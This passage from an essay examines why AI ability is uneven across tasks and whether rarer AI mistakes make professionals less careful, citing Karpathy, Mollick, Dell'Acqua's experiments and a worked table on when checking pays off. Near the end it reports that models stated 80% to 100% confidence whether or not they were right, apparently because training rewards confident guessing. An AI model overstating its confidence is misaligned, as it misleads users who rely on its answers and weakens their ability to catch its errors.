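Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer, attributes the unevenness to training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, he argues that models "spike" in ability near subjects where a computer can check the answer. Developers give a model a maths problem or a programming task, let it try many times, and have a program test each result. Training then makes the model more likely to use the approaches that led to right answers. The method works wherever a program can easily check the results.

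Few consulting recommendations meet that condition. A company can't invest in each of three brands in turn and compare the results. Developers could invent thousands of cases like Kleding's, each with a known answer, and train models on them. That might well move such cases inside the frontier without helping as much on real projects, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

Karpathy's account can't be the whole explanation. By his own description, this kind of training became a major stage only in 2025, and GPT-4 was already uneven in 2023. The account also doesn't easily explain why models had trouble counting letters, which is about as easy to check as a task can be. In Sana Labs' 2026 interview *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer, Lauren Crichton, observes that models were winning gold medals at mathematics Olympiads before OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT correctly counted the Rs in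 "strawberry". Progress evidently also depends on whether developers have worked on a particular weakness.

In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing in December 2025, Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, notes that hard mathematics was outside the frontier until recently and improved rapidly once it had become an obvious obstacle. He expects more such jumps as laboratories concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. But he also thinks some gaps will last, especially models' inability to learn permanently from new tasks.

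He gives an example in which a small gap in a model's abilities kept people involved. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews, which combine the findings of many medical studies. The work took two days, compared with about 12 years of human work, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. However, it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to handle the exceptions.

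Mollick describes what a model can do alone. By the 2026 article's definition, the 12 reviews were well inside the frontier, as long as an expert handled the exceptions.

### Whether a rarer mistake is harder to catch

If models are wrong less often, their users may stop looking for mistakes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that losses can emerge when AI does exceptionally well on adjacent tasks. Their experiment didn't test this, because it never varied how well GPT-4 had done beforehand. Nobody did both assignments, so a run of successes on the shoe tasks could not have made the people who got the brand case wrong less careful. The Great Reskill, a website about AI and work, wrongly describes the same consultants as checking their work on 18 tasks and then failing to check the nineteenth.

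An earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua is better evidence. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, and gave them AI help of differing quality. As Mollick recounts in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, recruiters with the good AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with the poor one. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so the AI couldn't generate arguments for its recommendations, but unlike the BCG study, it varied the quality of the advice.

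Evidence about newer models is less direct. BCG's data-science experiment and the one at Procter & Gamble both used tools built on GPT-4. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, covering 936 occasions when they used generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. That may have been reasonable on tasks the AI did well, and the survey can't show whether their accuracy fell as the consultants' accuracy did in the brand case.

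People may also lose the skill needed to spot errors. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors doing colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Critics pointed out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, so the cause of the drop is disputed.

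People could also check less without being careless. Suppose that a check takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of mistakes, and that a missed mistake takes ten hours to repair. Checking then saves time overall only if the model is wrong more than about 5.6% of the time (30 ÷ (0.9 × 600)). Someone who checks only when it saves time would get these results.

| Model's error rate | Worth checking? | Missed mistakes per 1,000 tasks | Average minutes lost per task |
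|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 20 | 42 |
| 6% | Yes | 6 | 34 |
| 4% | No | 40 | 24 |
| 0.5% | No | 5 | 3 |

When the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, nearly seven times as many mistakes get through, because the user sensibly stops checking. The average loss, counting both checking time and mistakes, still falls. But this is a problem when one person saves the half-hour of checking and another bears the loss from a mistake, as when a consultant skips the check and the client invests in the wrong brand. The problem shrinks again with a good enough model, since at an error rate of 0.5% fewer mistakes get through than in any other row of the table.

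The same arithmetic limits this argument, because users can't miss more than 100% of a model's mistakes. If users who once missed a third of the mistakes now miss all of them, but the newer model makes only a quarter as many, fewer mistakes get through. Total harm may therefore fall even if each remaining mistake is harder to catch, unless people also start giving the model work where mistakes do more harm.

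The argument would also be weaker if models reliably flagged their doubtful answers, because users could then check only those. But studies that Margondai and colleagues cite found that models up to 2025 tended to state 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. One proposed reason is that training and testing reward a confident guess more than an answer of "I don't know".

To test directly whether a model's good record makes people less careful, researchers could give two groups of professionals the same series of tasks, with a model that was right 60% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Both groups would then get the same final case, with the same plausible but wrong answer from the model. If they caught the error equally often, that would be strong evidence against the idea.
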